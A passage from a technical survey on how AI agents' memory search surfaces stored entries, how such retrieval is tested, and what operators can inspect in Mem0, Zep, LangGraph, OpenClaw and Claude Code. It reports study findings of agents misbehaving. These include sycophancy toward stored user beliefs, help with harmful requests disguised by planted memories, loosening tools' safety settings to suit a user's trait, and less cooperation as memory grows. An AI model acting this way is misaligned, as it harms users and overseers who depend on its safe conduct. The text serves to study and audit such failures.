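A model using the search in the table above scored only one to three points lower than one given exactly the relevant passages. On PersonaMem-v2, where the right answer depends on preferences that users reveal indirectly, the gap was 21 to 24 points.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a search misses on indirect requests. It tests each stored fact with a direct question and an indirect request. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy, and many sessions later the researchers ask the agent what the user is allergic to and also ask it for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the recipe request mentions neither nuts nor allergies. Across 125 such facts and six memory systems, the agents answered 76% to 100% of the direct questions correctly, but the fact reached the model's prompt for only 0.8%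 to 12% of the indirect requests.

GPT-5-mini could make the connection when the fact was in its prompt, giving a suitable answer to 84% of the indirect requests. The six memory systems reached at most 14.4%. Using an encoder that represents each text with eight times as many numbers helped only slightly. The researchers then replaced the search with a single file of at most 200 lines, which a model rewrote after every session and the software loaded in full. With this file, the agent handled 68.8% of the requests, but the line limit restricts how many facts the file can hold.

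These figures describe hard cases, not typical use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate pairs because a keyword or embedding search would have matched the fact too easily, and most of the remaining facts concern health and safety. GPT-5-mini also graded its own answers. But the gap is far too wide for these choices to explain all of it. It matters for auditing because an agent that recites a rule when asked may still not use it in its work. *MemDerive* (2026), a benchmark for memory of changing data, calls information "ungathered" when a system returns it on request but fails to collect it when a later step depends on it.

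Other researchers separate the causes as Goyal and Ray did, by replacing the search with a perfect one. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the store as the agent wrote it but gives the model the entries that contain the answer, along with similar entries that could mislead it. He and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 memory systems. For two of them, MAGMA and LightMem, accuracy with the right entries was far higher than when the systems searched for themselves, and close to accuracy with the original conversation, so the stores had kept the evidence but the search had missed it. Rewriting the conversation into entries seems to be part of the cause. The researchers found cases where a memory system had split the evidence across several entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it, and each of these changes can make the evidence harder to find than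 in the original turn.

Zhou and colleagues also supplied the right entries directly and found that, of the six memory systems they tested, some had stored the information but could not retrieve it, and others had lost it while writing. Both failures may become more common with use, as they did over the long conversations simulated in the benchmark *AMemGym* (2026).

Failed retrieval does not always cause most of an agent's errors. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too much to what they remember about a user, 61% to 62% of the errors of Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the search had found the relevant memory. The share varied widely by task. When a memory conflicted with other evidence, 95.7% of LightMem's errors were failures to retrieve that memory. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents must fill in a tool's settings from memory, missed retrievals remained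 the largest group of errors even for strong systems, but failures to use evidence the model had became more common as the systems improved.

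## Experiments on what surfaced entries do to an agent's behavior

An entry can reach the model without changing what it does. In Yuan and colleagues' nine memory systems, GPT-5-mini answered 4% to 8% of questions wrongly even though the retrieved entries contained enough information to answer correctly. A record of the surfaced entries therefore lists only possible causes of an action. Finding the actual causes requires changing the entries and checking whether the action changes too.

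### The same request with and without a memory

The basic experiment is a paired test, in which the tester runs the model with the surfaced entries in the prompt, runs it again without them, and compares the two actions. In the notation from earlier, the first run gives F(c, R(M, q)) and the second gives F(c, ∅), where ∅ means no entries. To test a single entry, the tester removes only that one.

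One pair of runs isn't enough, because a model can act differently on the same prompt. Suppose the agent that maintains a company's computers asks Dana before deleting files in 90% of runs with the Dana rule in its prompt and in 60% without it. The two runs in a pair would then match 58% of the time, and a tester could conclude that the rule has no effect. With 20 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 30-point difference would still be about 25 points either way. With 100 runs of each, it would be about 11 points.

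The result also depends on where the tester removes the entry. If the tester deletes it from the store, the next-ranked entry takes its place in the prompt, so the test compares one entry with another. That comparison shows an operator what would happen after a deletion. To measure the entry's own contribution, the tester has to remove it after the search, without replacing it.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) reports a test that varied only which memories the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro received. With all the candidate memories in its prompt, each with a note on its influence, the model failed on 42.5% of 200 requests. When memories with an influence score below 0.5 were left out, and the notes, instructions and judge stayed the same, it failed on 25.0%. Between the two conditions, 59 requests changed from failure to success and 24 from success to failure, though some of these changes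 may be chance variation. According to the paper, removing the whole block of memories shows only that an error depends on memory, not which entry caused it.

Agents that work in many steps are harder to compare, because one different action can change every later step. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) paired runs with and without memory on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. By step 14, the probability that a run with memory had diverged from its pair was 86% to 94%, whether the memories were helpful or conflicted with the situation. Among the runs that diverged, 27% to 42% of those with helpful memories returned to the original path, compared with 7% to 15% of those with conflicting ones. Two runs without memory can also diverge by chance, so testers need to compare such pairs too.

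### Entries that overlap or act together

A leave-one-out test, which removes one entry at a time, can go wrong when entries overlap. Suppose a request to delete old files surfaces both "Ask Dana before deleting anything on the shared drive" and "Dana signs off on deletions from the shared drive". The percentages below are invented.

| Entries in the prompt | Runs in which the agent asks Dana first |
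|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Only the first | 95% |
| Only the second | 90% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing the second entry alone changes nothing, and removing the first alone lowers the score by five points, but removing both lowers it by 75. Testing the entries only one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters much.

Other entries work only in combination. Suppose the agent writes to Tom in 90% of runs when its prompt contains both "Dana is away until Monday" and "Tom approves deletions when Dana is away", and never when it contains only one of them. Removing either entry lowers the rate by 90 points, so a leave-one-out test attributes the full effect to each entry separately. Adding either entry alone to an empty prompt has no effect, so a tester who adds them one at a time misses the combination.

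Testing every combination avoids both errors. A set of k entries has 2ᵏ subsets, or 32 for k = 5 and 1,024 for k = 10. At 20 runs per subset, a single query takes 640 or 20,480 runs. Testing only the full set and the versions with one or two entries removed needs fewer runs, since there are 16 versions for k = 5 and 56 for k = 10. This would reveal the overlap between the two Dana rules, but not an overlap among three entries that say the same thing. The tester could look for larger overlaps by removing groups of entries with similar embeddings.

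### Testing a memory before storing it

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses paired tests to decide whether an agent should store a memory. In its opening example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the software stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the agent leaves out the beef dishes.

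For each candidate memory, a language model writes three future requests. The memory should help with the first and make no difference to the second. The third changes something, such as the person concerned, so that the agent could wrongly apply the memory. The model answers each request twice, once without the memory (the control response) and once with it (the treatment response). The prompts are otherwise the same. Two further calls to the model then assess each pair:

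- A judge picks the better response without seeing the memory or knowing which response had access to it.
- An auditor sees the memory and both responses, decides whether the memory changed the response, and labels the effect.

The auditor has four labels. *Utility* means the memory made the response more personal in an accurate and appropriate way. *Unnecessary* means it added something harmless but irrelevant. *Risk* covers harm such as mixing up two people or applying a fact too broadly. *Neutral* means the memory made no material difference.

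Zhang and colleagues keep the two assessments apart because the judge may prefer the treatment response for reasons unrelated to the memory, such as better organization. A positive score therefore requires both a better response and the auditor's finding that the memory was responsible. The software averages the scores for the three requests and stores the memory if the result is positive. A memory that helped with the first request (+1), made no difference to the second (0) and had a risky effect on the third (−1.5) would average −0.17, so the software would reject it.

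The researchers compared these decisions with those that users had made about 1,079 memories. ConMem agreed with the users 75.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 72.6% without the judge and to 55.1% without the auditor. The auditor seems essential to the method, but the overall result is modest, because users wanted to keep 72.2% of the memories and storing everything would have scored only three points lower. ConMem accepted 89.0% of the memories that users wanted and rejected 39.3% of those they didn't. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Qwen3.8-Max, it rejected 55.3% of the unwanted ones. ConMem did worst on memories that an agent applies in the wrong context, catching 12.9% of them. The third request often failed to bring out the harm, so the result depends heavily on which situations the model generates.

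ConMem also differs from a test of a working agent in several ways. It puts the memory straight into the prompt, without a search, and tests it alone, so the effect of the two entries about Dana and Tom would not show up. Each version of the prompt gets only one response, at the model's least random setting. The auditor infers a cause by reading two texts, whereas repeated runs would measure how often the behavior changes. The conversations behind the memories are synthetic. ConMem takes at least 14 model calls per memory, or 2,800 for a store of 200 entries.

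### Retrieved examples that teach the wrong lesson

Some agents store solved problems and retrieve a few as examples for a new one. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) study cases in which such examples lead a model to a belief that is wrong for the new problem, which they call false memory. In one experiment, they tagged every positive film review among the examples with "[!]", then gave the model a negative review with the same tag to see whether it would call it positive.

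Their method, FAME, measures how the model's internal state changes when the question changes and the examples stay the same:

shift = (1/N) × Σᵢ [h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ)]

Here N is the number of examples, qᵢ is the question from example i, M₋ᵢ is the set of the other examples, and q′ is the altered question. The model's internal state just before it answers is h, a list of numbers. For each example in turn, FAME takes the example out, gives the model its question as a new one, and compares the resulting state with the state for the altered question. It then checks the direction of the average shift, and reports a false memory if the altered question calls for a different answer but the state barely moves towards that answer. Despite the leave-one-out notation, the formula doesn't measure how much each example contributes, because the example taken out only supplies a question for comparison.

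FAME's scores separated false memories from sound ones with an AUROC of 76% to 97% in controlled tests and 72% to 86% on three more realistic benchmarks. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would give 50%. The model's confidence in its answers had a much lower AUROC, 50% to 68% in the controlled tests. In one coding example, the model used the required function for one request and a function no longer in the library for another, with a confidence of about 0.96 both times. Tran and colleagues conclude that answers alone cannot reveal false memory. But their evidence is about confidence, and someone who knew the right answer could still see the mistake. FAME also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models as a service generally don't provide.

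The effect grew with the number of examples. In one set of arithmetic problems, the examples taught the model to double a total whenever a question mentioned Tuesday. A new question mentioned Tuesday but asked for the plain total, which was 50. The model answered correctly with one to eight examples in its prompt, but answered 100 with twelve or more. The same trend appeared across the arithmetic tests. In the coding tests, the model was supposed to use the same library version as the examples, and it did so more reliably when given more of them. Retrieving more entries of one kind therefore made the model more likely to follow their pattern, whether or not it suited the task.

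This also shows why a leave-one-out test can fail. With 16 of the Tuesday examples in the prompt, removing any one would leave 15, and the model would presumably still answer 100, so the test would not identify any of them as a cause. These results come from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and a larger one may be harder to mislead.

### Use, ignore, update or ask

A model that receives a memory still has to decide what to do with it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, gave models a user's history and a task, and asked whether the model should use the memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user. Their first 480 cases were flawed, because a simple classifier based on word counts got 89.6% of them right. They then wrote 160 new cases in 40 families of four. Within each family, the task was word for word the same and only the four history records changed,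 so that a different choice was right each time. Two people who hadn't seen the answer key agreed with it on every case.

Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 44.0% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 54.8%, while random guessing would give 25%. Llama never got all four cases in a family right, and GPT-OSS got all four right in 1.7% of attempts. A model that responds to the records' content should change its choice when that content changes, and these models rarely did so consistently. Common errors included seeing conflicts between records that didn't conflict, ignoring the task, and giving too much weight to the newest record.

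The choices also varied from run to run. Over three runs, Llama made the same choice every time on 69.4% of the cases and GPT-OSS on 83.1%, so in a single paired test this variation could easily look like an effect of memory. Having the models first name the state of the memory, such as out of date or incomplete, didn't reliably improve their choices. The models only chose labels and took no actions, and both are well behind the strongest models of 2026.

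### More memory, different conduct

Giving an agent a longer memory can make it less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if all cooperate. They tested seven models on four games of up to 500 rounds, letting players see between none and 80 of the past rounds. Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of rounds when it saw the last two and in 9.5% when it saw the last 80. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above at every memory length.

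The researchers then checked whether a longer prompt alone could cause the decline. They kept the length the same but replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation, so the content of the memories mattered, not just their number. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single defection draws retaliation, and a long window keeps both the defection and the retaliation visible for many rounds. The players didn't search their memories, because the software showed them the latest rounds. Their own moves also became the history they saw next, so the experiment doesn't hold the memory store fixed. Each setting had only three runs, and with long histories the results varied widely between runs.

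In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), agents collected guidelines from their own past work, and no single amount was best for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of its tasks without guidelines. A summary of twelve guidelines, which the researchers thought read well, added 2.9 percentage points, while the full set of 191 added 9.5. Most of the full set were lessons from a single occasion, which a summarizer tends to drop. GPT-OSS-120B completed 39.9% of its tasks without guidelines, 51.2% with its full set, and 55.4% with about 29 retrieved ones.

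Behavior can also change when the software processes experiences differently before storing them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that the same experiences produced quite different memories depending on the order and grouping in which a model summarized them, and that some agents performed worse than they did with no memory. *MemForm* (2026) found that individually valid experiences could lead to undesirable behavior depending on which ones the software kept. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which stored notes sometimes stated a user's claim with more certainty than the user had. Agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. All of these experiments changed the stored text, so an auditor could in principle find the cause by reading the store.

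### Varying only the search and measuring whether the agent follows a rule

No published experiment seems to measure how well an agent keeps to a stored goal or rule while only the retrieval step varies, though several come close. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), like *Keep It InMind*, pairs direct questions with tasks. In its example, an agent remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. *TriggerBench* (2026) measures how often memory systems retrieve a stored constraint when it applies. It compares three systems that rely on embedding search with one that also always keeps a block of up to 2,000 characters in the prompt. The systems also differ in what they store, with some keeping conversations word for word and others keeping condensed facts.

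The closest experiment is in *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026). Its benchmark has 71 scenarios for a financial analyst agent and a customer support agent. In each one, a person corrects the agent during work on one company, and the agent then gets a task about another company that tests whether it applies the correction. Every test uses the same agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same tools and instructions, and only the text that the memory system adds to its prompt differs. A model scores compliance against a checklist, and scores are averaged over five runs.

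| Memory system | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Plain chunks of past sessions, found by hybrid search | 55% |
| Chunks with added annotations | 63% |
| A graph that links the steps of past sessions | 70% |
| The graph, plus rules drawn from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% |
| Corrections rewritten as rules and shown at the step where they apply | 95% |

The same agent followed between about half and nearly all of the corrections, depending on the memory system. But the systems differ in how they store corrections, word them and place them in the prompt, as well as in which ones they select. Wording itself mattered, since the agent reliably followed text phrased as a rule and often ignored the raw corrections. The researchers also designed both the benchmark and the best-scoring system. They describe one failure of selection in which a rule about adding "USD" to amounts is missed because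 it has no embedding similarity to a question about a company called Beta Inc. Their final system avoids this by adding formatting rules to the prompt without a search.

An experiment that isolates the effect of the search would start with one fixed store, such as several hundred entries from the payment agent's work, including Priya's rule about new suppliers. The researchers would write tasks that fall under the rule but don't mention it, and similar tasks that don't fall under it. They would run the same agent on every task with different encoders, keyword search, hybrid retrieval and several values of k, without letting it write new entries. The software would record whether the rule surfaced and whether the agent contacted Priya before calling the payment tool, so no judge would have to grade an answer. To find the upper and lower limits of the search's effect, the researchers would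 also run the agent with the rule always in the prompt and with the rule removed from the store.

The results could separate the effect of the search from the effect of the model:

adherence = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀

Here s is the share of runs in which the rule surfaces, a₁ is how often the agent asks Priya when it has the rule, and a₀ is how often it asks without the rule. Suppose a₁ is 95% and a₀ is 40%. With the same memory store, the agent asks Priya in 89.5% of runs if the search surfaces the rule 90% of the time, and in 56.5% if the search surfaces it 30% of the time, a difference of 33 points. If a₀ is 90% for a more careful model and a₁ is still 95%, the same two searches differ by only 3 points.

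The formula assumes that the other surfaced entries don't affect whether the agent asks. But a note praising fast payments, for example, could make the agent less likely to wait for Priya. The researchers could check this with the paired test, adding and removing the rule by hand while keeping the other entries fixed.

A goal such as keeping costs down would be harder to test, because it affects many small choices and no single action shows whether the agent follows it. The researchers would have to score whole runs and record what surfaced at each step. Timing matters even for Priya's rule, which must surface before the agent pays the invoice to affect the payment.

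## What operators of deployed memory systems can inspect

An operator who wants to run that experiment, or to find out why an agent paid the printing company without asking Priya, depends on what the memory software shows about its searches. Mem0 and Zep sell memory software that developers build into their agents. Letta offers a platform for agents that manage their own memory, and LangChain's LangGraph is a toolkit for building agents. OpenClaw and Claude Code are finished agents with their own memory features.

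The table compares the six systems using their makers' own descriptions, not independent test results. The sources are Mem0's *Search Memory*, Letta's *Archival memory*, Zep's *Searching the Graph*, LangChain's *Stores* and *How to add semantic search to your agent deployment*, OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference*, and Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code.

| System and date of documentation | Default ranking | Scores | Entries below the cutoff | What an operator can see of the surfaced entries | Upgrades |
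|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, June 2026 | Cosine similarity, with optional keyword and name matching in the open-source version | Yes, and the open-source version can itemise them | Only if the caller raises the limit | The list that the search returns | The hosted version 3 handles time-related queries in a new way, with the same output format |
| Letta, July 2026 | Embedding search, when the agent calls a search tool | None described | Further pages on request | The agent's search calls and their results | Not described |
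| Zep, 2026 | Embedding and BM25 results, merged by rank | On every result | Further pages, up to a limit | A list, or one finished block of text | A single search call became one call per type of result |
| LangChain's LangGraph, 2026 | None until the developer sets up an encoder, then similarity | One similarity score per result | Dropped without notice, but the caller can ask for more | The list that the search returns | A new encoder means re-embedding everything, with no tool for it |
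| OpenClaw, June 2026 | 0.7 × embedding score + 0.3 × BM25 | None described | None described | Start-up files, plus the results of search calls | Embedding search stops, with a warning, until the operator rebuilds the index |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, undated | None for the files it loads at the start | None | Nothing is ranked, but size limits apply | The files themselves | No index to rebuild |

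### Scores and near misses

In the open-source version of Mem0, a developer can request a breakdown of search scores. Each returned entry then comes with its similarity score, its rescaled BM25 score, any bonus for matching names, the combined score, the highest score it could have had and the threshold it had to pass. This shows an operator whether an entry was returned mainly because of shared words, but the similarity score is still a single number from the encoder.

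The explanation covers only the entries the search returned. To learn why Priya's rule was missing, an operator would have to repeat the search with a higher limit and a lower threshold until the rule appeared, then read its scores. Mem0 also "cleans and enriches" each query before computing its embedding, so the encoder may receive words that are not in the agent's transcript.

Zep's default score is less informative, because it throws the similarities away. Zep ranks the entries once by embedding and once by BM25, then adds 1/rank from the two lists. Suppose Priya's rule ranks second by embedding and tenth by BM25, and a note about the printing company ranks third on both lists:

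- Priya's rule: 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.60
- the printing note: 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67

The note moves ahead. The rule's score would be the same whether it had missed first place on the embedding list narrowly or by a wide margin. Near misses are easy to find in Zep, however, which ranks the results once and keeps the order. A developer can page through the entries below the cutoff, up to 50 at a time, until the ranked set ends.

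For most assistants, however, Zep recommends a different call, which searches several kinds of stored item and returns a single block of text, 2,500 characters long by default. An internal re-ranker that developers can't replace selects what goes into the block. The operator can read the block and see whether the length limit cut it short. On request, Zep also lists the selected items with their ranks, but not the items left out. If a query contains a phrase such as "last week", a trained model classifies whether the user meant it as a time limit. If so, the software searches only that period and states the dates in the block, where the operator can see them.

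*Scoring Pipeline*, from the documentation of the memory library Cognitive Memory, describes a search that reports how many candidates entered and left each stage, such as keyword search or re-ranking. An operator could see from these counts that the re-ranker had discarded most of the candidates, but not whether Priya's rule was one of those discarded.

In LangGraph, a developer can save a memory entry with indexing turned off, which LangChain describes as "still retrievable, but not searchable". A developer can also have the software embed only one field of an entry. One of LangChain's examples embeds the sentence about a user's love of Italian cuisine but not the field recording that it came up in a discussion of dinner plans. Someone who lists the whole store sees both fields, but the stored text doesn't show which one the search uses.

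### When the ranking changes without an error

LangGraph's stores have no embedding search by default. A search without a query returns at most ten entries by default and doesn't indicate whether it left any out. The order depends on the storage. The version for production databases returns the most recently updated entries first, while the in-memory version, meant for development and testing, returns the oldest first. With 50 entries and the default limit, a developer's tests would therefore give the agent the ten oldest, while the live system would give it the ten most recently updated.

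Outages can change the ranking too. If Zep's encoder is unavailable, the search continues with keywords alone, and Zep acknowledges that it may find less. In OpenClaw, if the operator has named a remote encoder and the software can't reach it, the search returns a message that it is unavailable. If the operator hasn't named one, the search can continue on keywords. Returning the message is more disruptive but easier to notice, since an agent that gets keyword results has no sign that entries matching by meaning are missing.

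Re-rankers can also fail. Hindsight's *Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026), a post by a vendor of memory software, describes the final re-ranking as the stage that "decides what your agent actually reads", and describes a subtle fault that turns the re-ranker into a sort by date. In Mem0, a failed re-ranker call produces a warning in the log, and a result without a score field means that the re-ranker wasn't applied. Mem0's documentation is inconsistent about whether re-ranking is on by default. According to the search page, it is the default once a developer has set up a re-ranker, but according to the page on re-rankers, it must be requested for each search.

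Operators may not notice when an upgrade changes how a memory system searches. Version 3 of Mem0's hosted service added temporal reasoning to search, but its responses look the same as before, so an operator would notice only by comparing results from before and after. By contrast, open-source code that passes a user's ID in the old place stops with an error in version 3, so developers notice at once.

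Changing the encoder is the riskiest case, because a half-converted store like Goyal and Ray's performs worse without raising an error. LangChain allows only one encoder per deployment, partly to prevent such mixtures, but leaves the re-embedding to the developer. If the operator changes the encoder, the chunking or certain other settings, OpenClaw detects that the existing index no longer fits them. It then pauses embedding search and reports the mismatch. Until the operator rebuilds the index, the agent presumably has only keyword search.

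### Short files and pinned rules

OpenClaw's vendor tells users that the model remembers only what the software saves to disk and that "there is no hidden state". This is true of the memory store and nearly true of MEMORY.md, which loads without a search, but not of the daily notes that the agent has to search for.

Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* makes the same division between memory blocks, which are always in the prompt, and archival memory, which the agent has to search. Letta advises developers to put anything that should always be visible into a block. An operator who finds Priya's rule in a block knows that the rule is in the prompt at every payment, whatever the invoice is about.

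This works only while the text is short. Claw Times, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, puts the default limit at 20,000 characters for each start-up file and 150,000 for all of them together. One file can therefore hold about 360 rules as long as Priya's. Letta gives the example of an agent with more than 30,000 archival memories. If each were as long as Priya's rule, they would take up about 1.65 million characters, 11 times OpenClaw's total limit.

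When a memory file nears its size limit, a model often decides what stays in it. What the agent sees is then chosen when the file is written, not when the agent searches. An operator can read and correct the file before the agent acts on it, but can't check search results in advance, because the query doesn't exist yet. The file doesn't show what the model left out, so an operator can find that only by comparing the file with earlier versions or the original conversations.

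The file on disk may also differ from what the agent loads for reasons other than length. OpenClaw keeps a memory file out of the prompt if its records mark the file as untrusted, so someone who only opened the file would read rules that the model never received. OpenClaw logs a warning, and a diagnostic command lists each excluded file with the time and session of the last recorded change. OpenClaw records only the latest change, so the listed session may be later than the one that made the file untrusted.

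Loading a rule doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and Claude Code's own notes as context, "not enforced configuration", and says that Claude follows specific and concise instructions more consistently. To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is code that runs before the agent uses a tool. A hook could refuse every payment to a supplier with no payment history until Priya approved it. The rule would no longer depend on memory, but the developer would have to know it in advance and be able to write it as code.

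### Keyword searches that the agent runs as commands

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all keep their memory in plain files without an index, according to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, an unofficial comparison. To find a note that didn't load at the start, these agents can open a file or run a text search with a command such as grep, which prints every line containing a given word.

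Suppose the payment agent keeps its notes in such files and searches them for "supplier" before it pays the printing company. The command prints Priya's rule along with every other line that contains the word. If the agent searches for "printing" instead, the rule doesn't appear, because it doesn't contain that word. The transcript shows the command and its output, and an operator who reruns the command on the same files gets the same lines. The search uses no encoder or scores, so it leaves out a line only if the line doesn't contain the search word, which anyone can check by reading it.

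The operator still can't see why the agent searched for "printing" and not "supplier". The language model chose the word, and it might have chosen another if the invoice had been worded differently. Text search also depends more on exact wording than embedding search does, so a search for "vendor" misses the rule. An agent can make up for this by trying several words, and if those searches fail, the transcript is still evidence that it looked.

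The agent may also not search at all. Letta's agents search archival memory through a tool, so operators can see their queries too, though an embedding ranks the results. If an agent "forgets" to use this memory, an October 2025 version of Letta's *Best Practices* advises developers to first tell it to search more consistently. If that fails, it advises setting a rule that forces a search at the start of every turn. Letta warned that Anthropic's models might not obey such rules, because they didn't support the strict output format that the rules depend on. Even when a search is forced, the model chooses the wording of the query.

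Letta also suggests that an agent record in a memory block which searches worked. An operator can read this record, but it is the model's own account of its searches, so the search calls in the transcript are better evidence.

### Text under version control

Claude Code and OpenClaw store memories as ordinary text files, so an operator can put them under version control with a program such as Git, which records every saved change. The operator can then see when Priya's rule entered the file, whether an agent later reworded it, and what the whole store contained on the day of the payment. OpenClaw's own records of writes to these files keep only the latest change. Version control also lets the operator undo a bad edit without losing the rest of the file.

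Version control of an agent's notes records the store, M, but not the search, R. By default, OpenClaw keeps its text in one folder, its search index in another and its settings in a separate file, so a history of the text folder doesn't include the embeddings or the weights. To reproduce an old ranking, the operator would also need the settings and the encoder from that day. If the optional age adjustment is on, they would need the date too, because OpenClaw by default halves an entry's score for every 30 days of age. Operators can version the settings file as easily as the notes, but many use an encoder hosted by another company and can't save a copy of it.

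If a memory file loads whole, its version history shows the text that the model received, provided the operator knows which version was on disk when the session began and the file was within its limits.

### MemGate, a learned filter on similarity

Agents that read whole files or use text commands select memories without an encoder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, keep the encoder and add a second neural network, MemGate, to correct its mistakes, because an entry can be similar to a request and still be unsuitable for it. For example, an agent may have stored that a user is impatient. If it retrieves that entry while changing a company's systems, it may skip a validation step or turn off logging, although the user's impatience has nothing to do with the job.

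MemGate works on the candidates that an ordinary similarity search has found. The network receives the query's embedding, the entry's embedding and the products of their matching numbers. From these it calculates a gate, g, with one value between 0 and 1 for each of the 384 numbers in the entry's embedding. The software multiplies the entry's embedding by the gate, number by number, and calculates the cosine again:

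new score = cos(q, e × g)

In the earlier example with two numbers per text, the question about Lena's dog was at (3, 4) and her remark was at (4, 3), which gave the remark a score of 0.96. If MemGate gave the remark the gate (1, 0.1), its embedding would become (4, 0.3) and its score would fall to about 0.66. The software then passes on the k entries with the highest new scores, without changing their text.

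The researchers trained the network on 1,640 artificial examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Each contains a query, a suitable memory and an unsuitable one, and training raises the suitable memory's score relative to the other's. The table shows the failure rates of OpenClaw running on GPT-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues do not report a failure rate without memory for the first test.

| Failure | No memory | OpenClaw's own search | With MemGate |
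|---|---|---|---|
| Using a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life | – | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Helping with a harmful request that planted memories make look innocent | 2.5% | 16.8% | 4.4% |
| Agreeing with the user's stored beliefs against the evidence | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Changing a tool's safety settings to suit a personal trait | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |

The filter nearly removed the first two failures but reduced sycophancy, the third, by only two points. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining sycophancy to the model itself, which often agrees too readily even without memory. The drop in the fourth row is also less certain, because it amounts to nine of only 105 cases. The improvement was much larger with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate of unsafe tool settings was 77.1% to 91.4% across four memory systems, 25.7% to 28.6% with MemGate and 22.9% without memory.

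With the filter, OpenClaw's overall score on LoCoMo, a test of long-term conversational memory, rose from 38.9 to 40.8, though its score on the open-domain questions fell from 22.8 to 16.9. The median search time rose from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds.

A language model wrote the training examples, and other models judged the failures. The paper's introduction gives the rate of unsafe tool settings without memory as 5.1%, but the rates in its results range from 22.9% to 54.3%, depending on the model. The higher rates are presumably correct, and they make the effect of memory smaller than the introduction suggests.

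MemGate improved selection but added another component that nobody can read. It has about nine million parameters, and it lowers an entry's score using a list of 384 unlabelled numbers that changes with every query. For any one query, an operator can compare the rankings before and after MemGate's filtering, see which entries it removed and judge whether it should have kept them. None of the tests checked how MemGate treats an operator's rule. If it scored Priya's rule as unrelated to an invoice for printing, the rule would drop out of the prompt even if ranking by similarity alone would have kept it.

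*Learn to Memorize* (2025) describes a similar change to Smallville's scoring rule. It replaces the manually set weights with a procedure that learns from the agent's interactions, and a trained model rates each memory's importance. With fixed weights, someone who had the entries' scores could work out the ranking by hand, as in the Dana rule example. With learned weights, they would also have to find out what the procedure had learned, and check again each time it learned more.

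## Testing which queries bring an entry up

An operator who fears that the search ranks Priya's rule too low can test this before a wrong payment happens. Anyone with access to the memory system can run searches and note which entries come up. An auditor can put together a set of queries for this purpose, called a probe set, and run it through the real search, with the same encoder, weights, filters and re-ranker that the agent uses. The results are evidence about what the agent's future searches will return.

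### Counting how often each entry surfaces

Researchers have measured document search this way since 2008, when Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, proposed judging a search system by how retrievable it makes each document, as well as by the quality of its results. For an entry e, their measure is

r(e) = Σ o(q) × f(rank of e for q, c)

The sum runs over all queries q. The weight o(q) is how likely someone is to issue the query, and f is 1 if the entry ranks in the top c and 0 otherwise. For an agent's memory, c equals k. If every query has a weight of 1, r(e) is the number of queries that bring up the entry.

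The idea comes from transport planning, which counts the jobs or restaurants that a resident can reach within a given travel time. *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, a companion paper that the two published in the same year and reposted in 2024, compares a query to a bus route and the ranked documents to its stops. Planners also use a weighted count, in which more distant places count for less. The equivalent for search replaces f with 1 divided by a power of the rank. The all-or-nothing count suits an agent better, because the model either receives an entry or doesn't.

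The weights depend on what the auditor cares about. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) weights each query by the number of users who issued it and sets c to 100. An auditor of the payment agent could weight queries by how often the agent writes them, or give extra weight to those it writes just before a payment.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income or wealth, condenses all the scores into one number. With N entries sorted from the least to the most retrievable, it is

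G = Σ (2i − N − 1) × r(eᵢ) / (N × Σ r(eᵢ))

Suppose four entries surface 0, 1, 2 and 5 times. The numerator is (−3 × 0) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (3 × 5) = 16 and the denominator is 4 × 8 = 32, so G is 0.5. G would be 0 if all four surfaced equally often, and it approaches 1 when only a few entries in a large store ever surface.

A high Gini coefficient isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that pays bills ought to retrieve its notes on suppliers more often than a note about the office party. *T-Retrievability* (2025) argues that the standard measure can penalise good ranking models for this reason, and computes the coefficient within topics as well. Splade had the most even exposure over the whole collection (0.39), but Mono-T5 had the most even exposure within narrow topics (0.28 on average). The coefficient is most useful for comparing two settings of the same search on the same store and probe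 set. It doesn't identify the entries that never surface, so an auditor also needs the individual counts.

### What a count of zero allows

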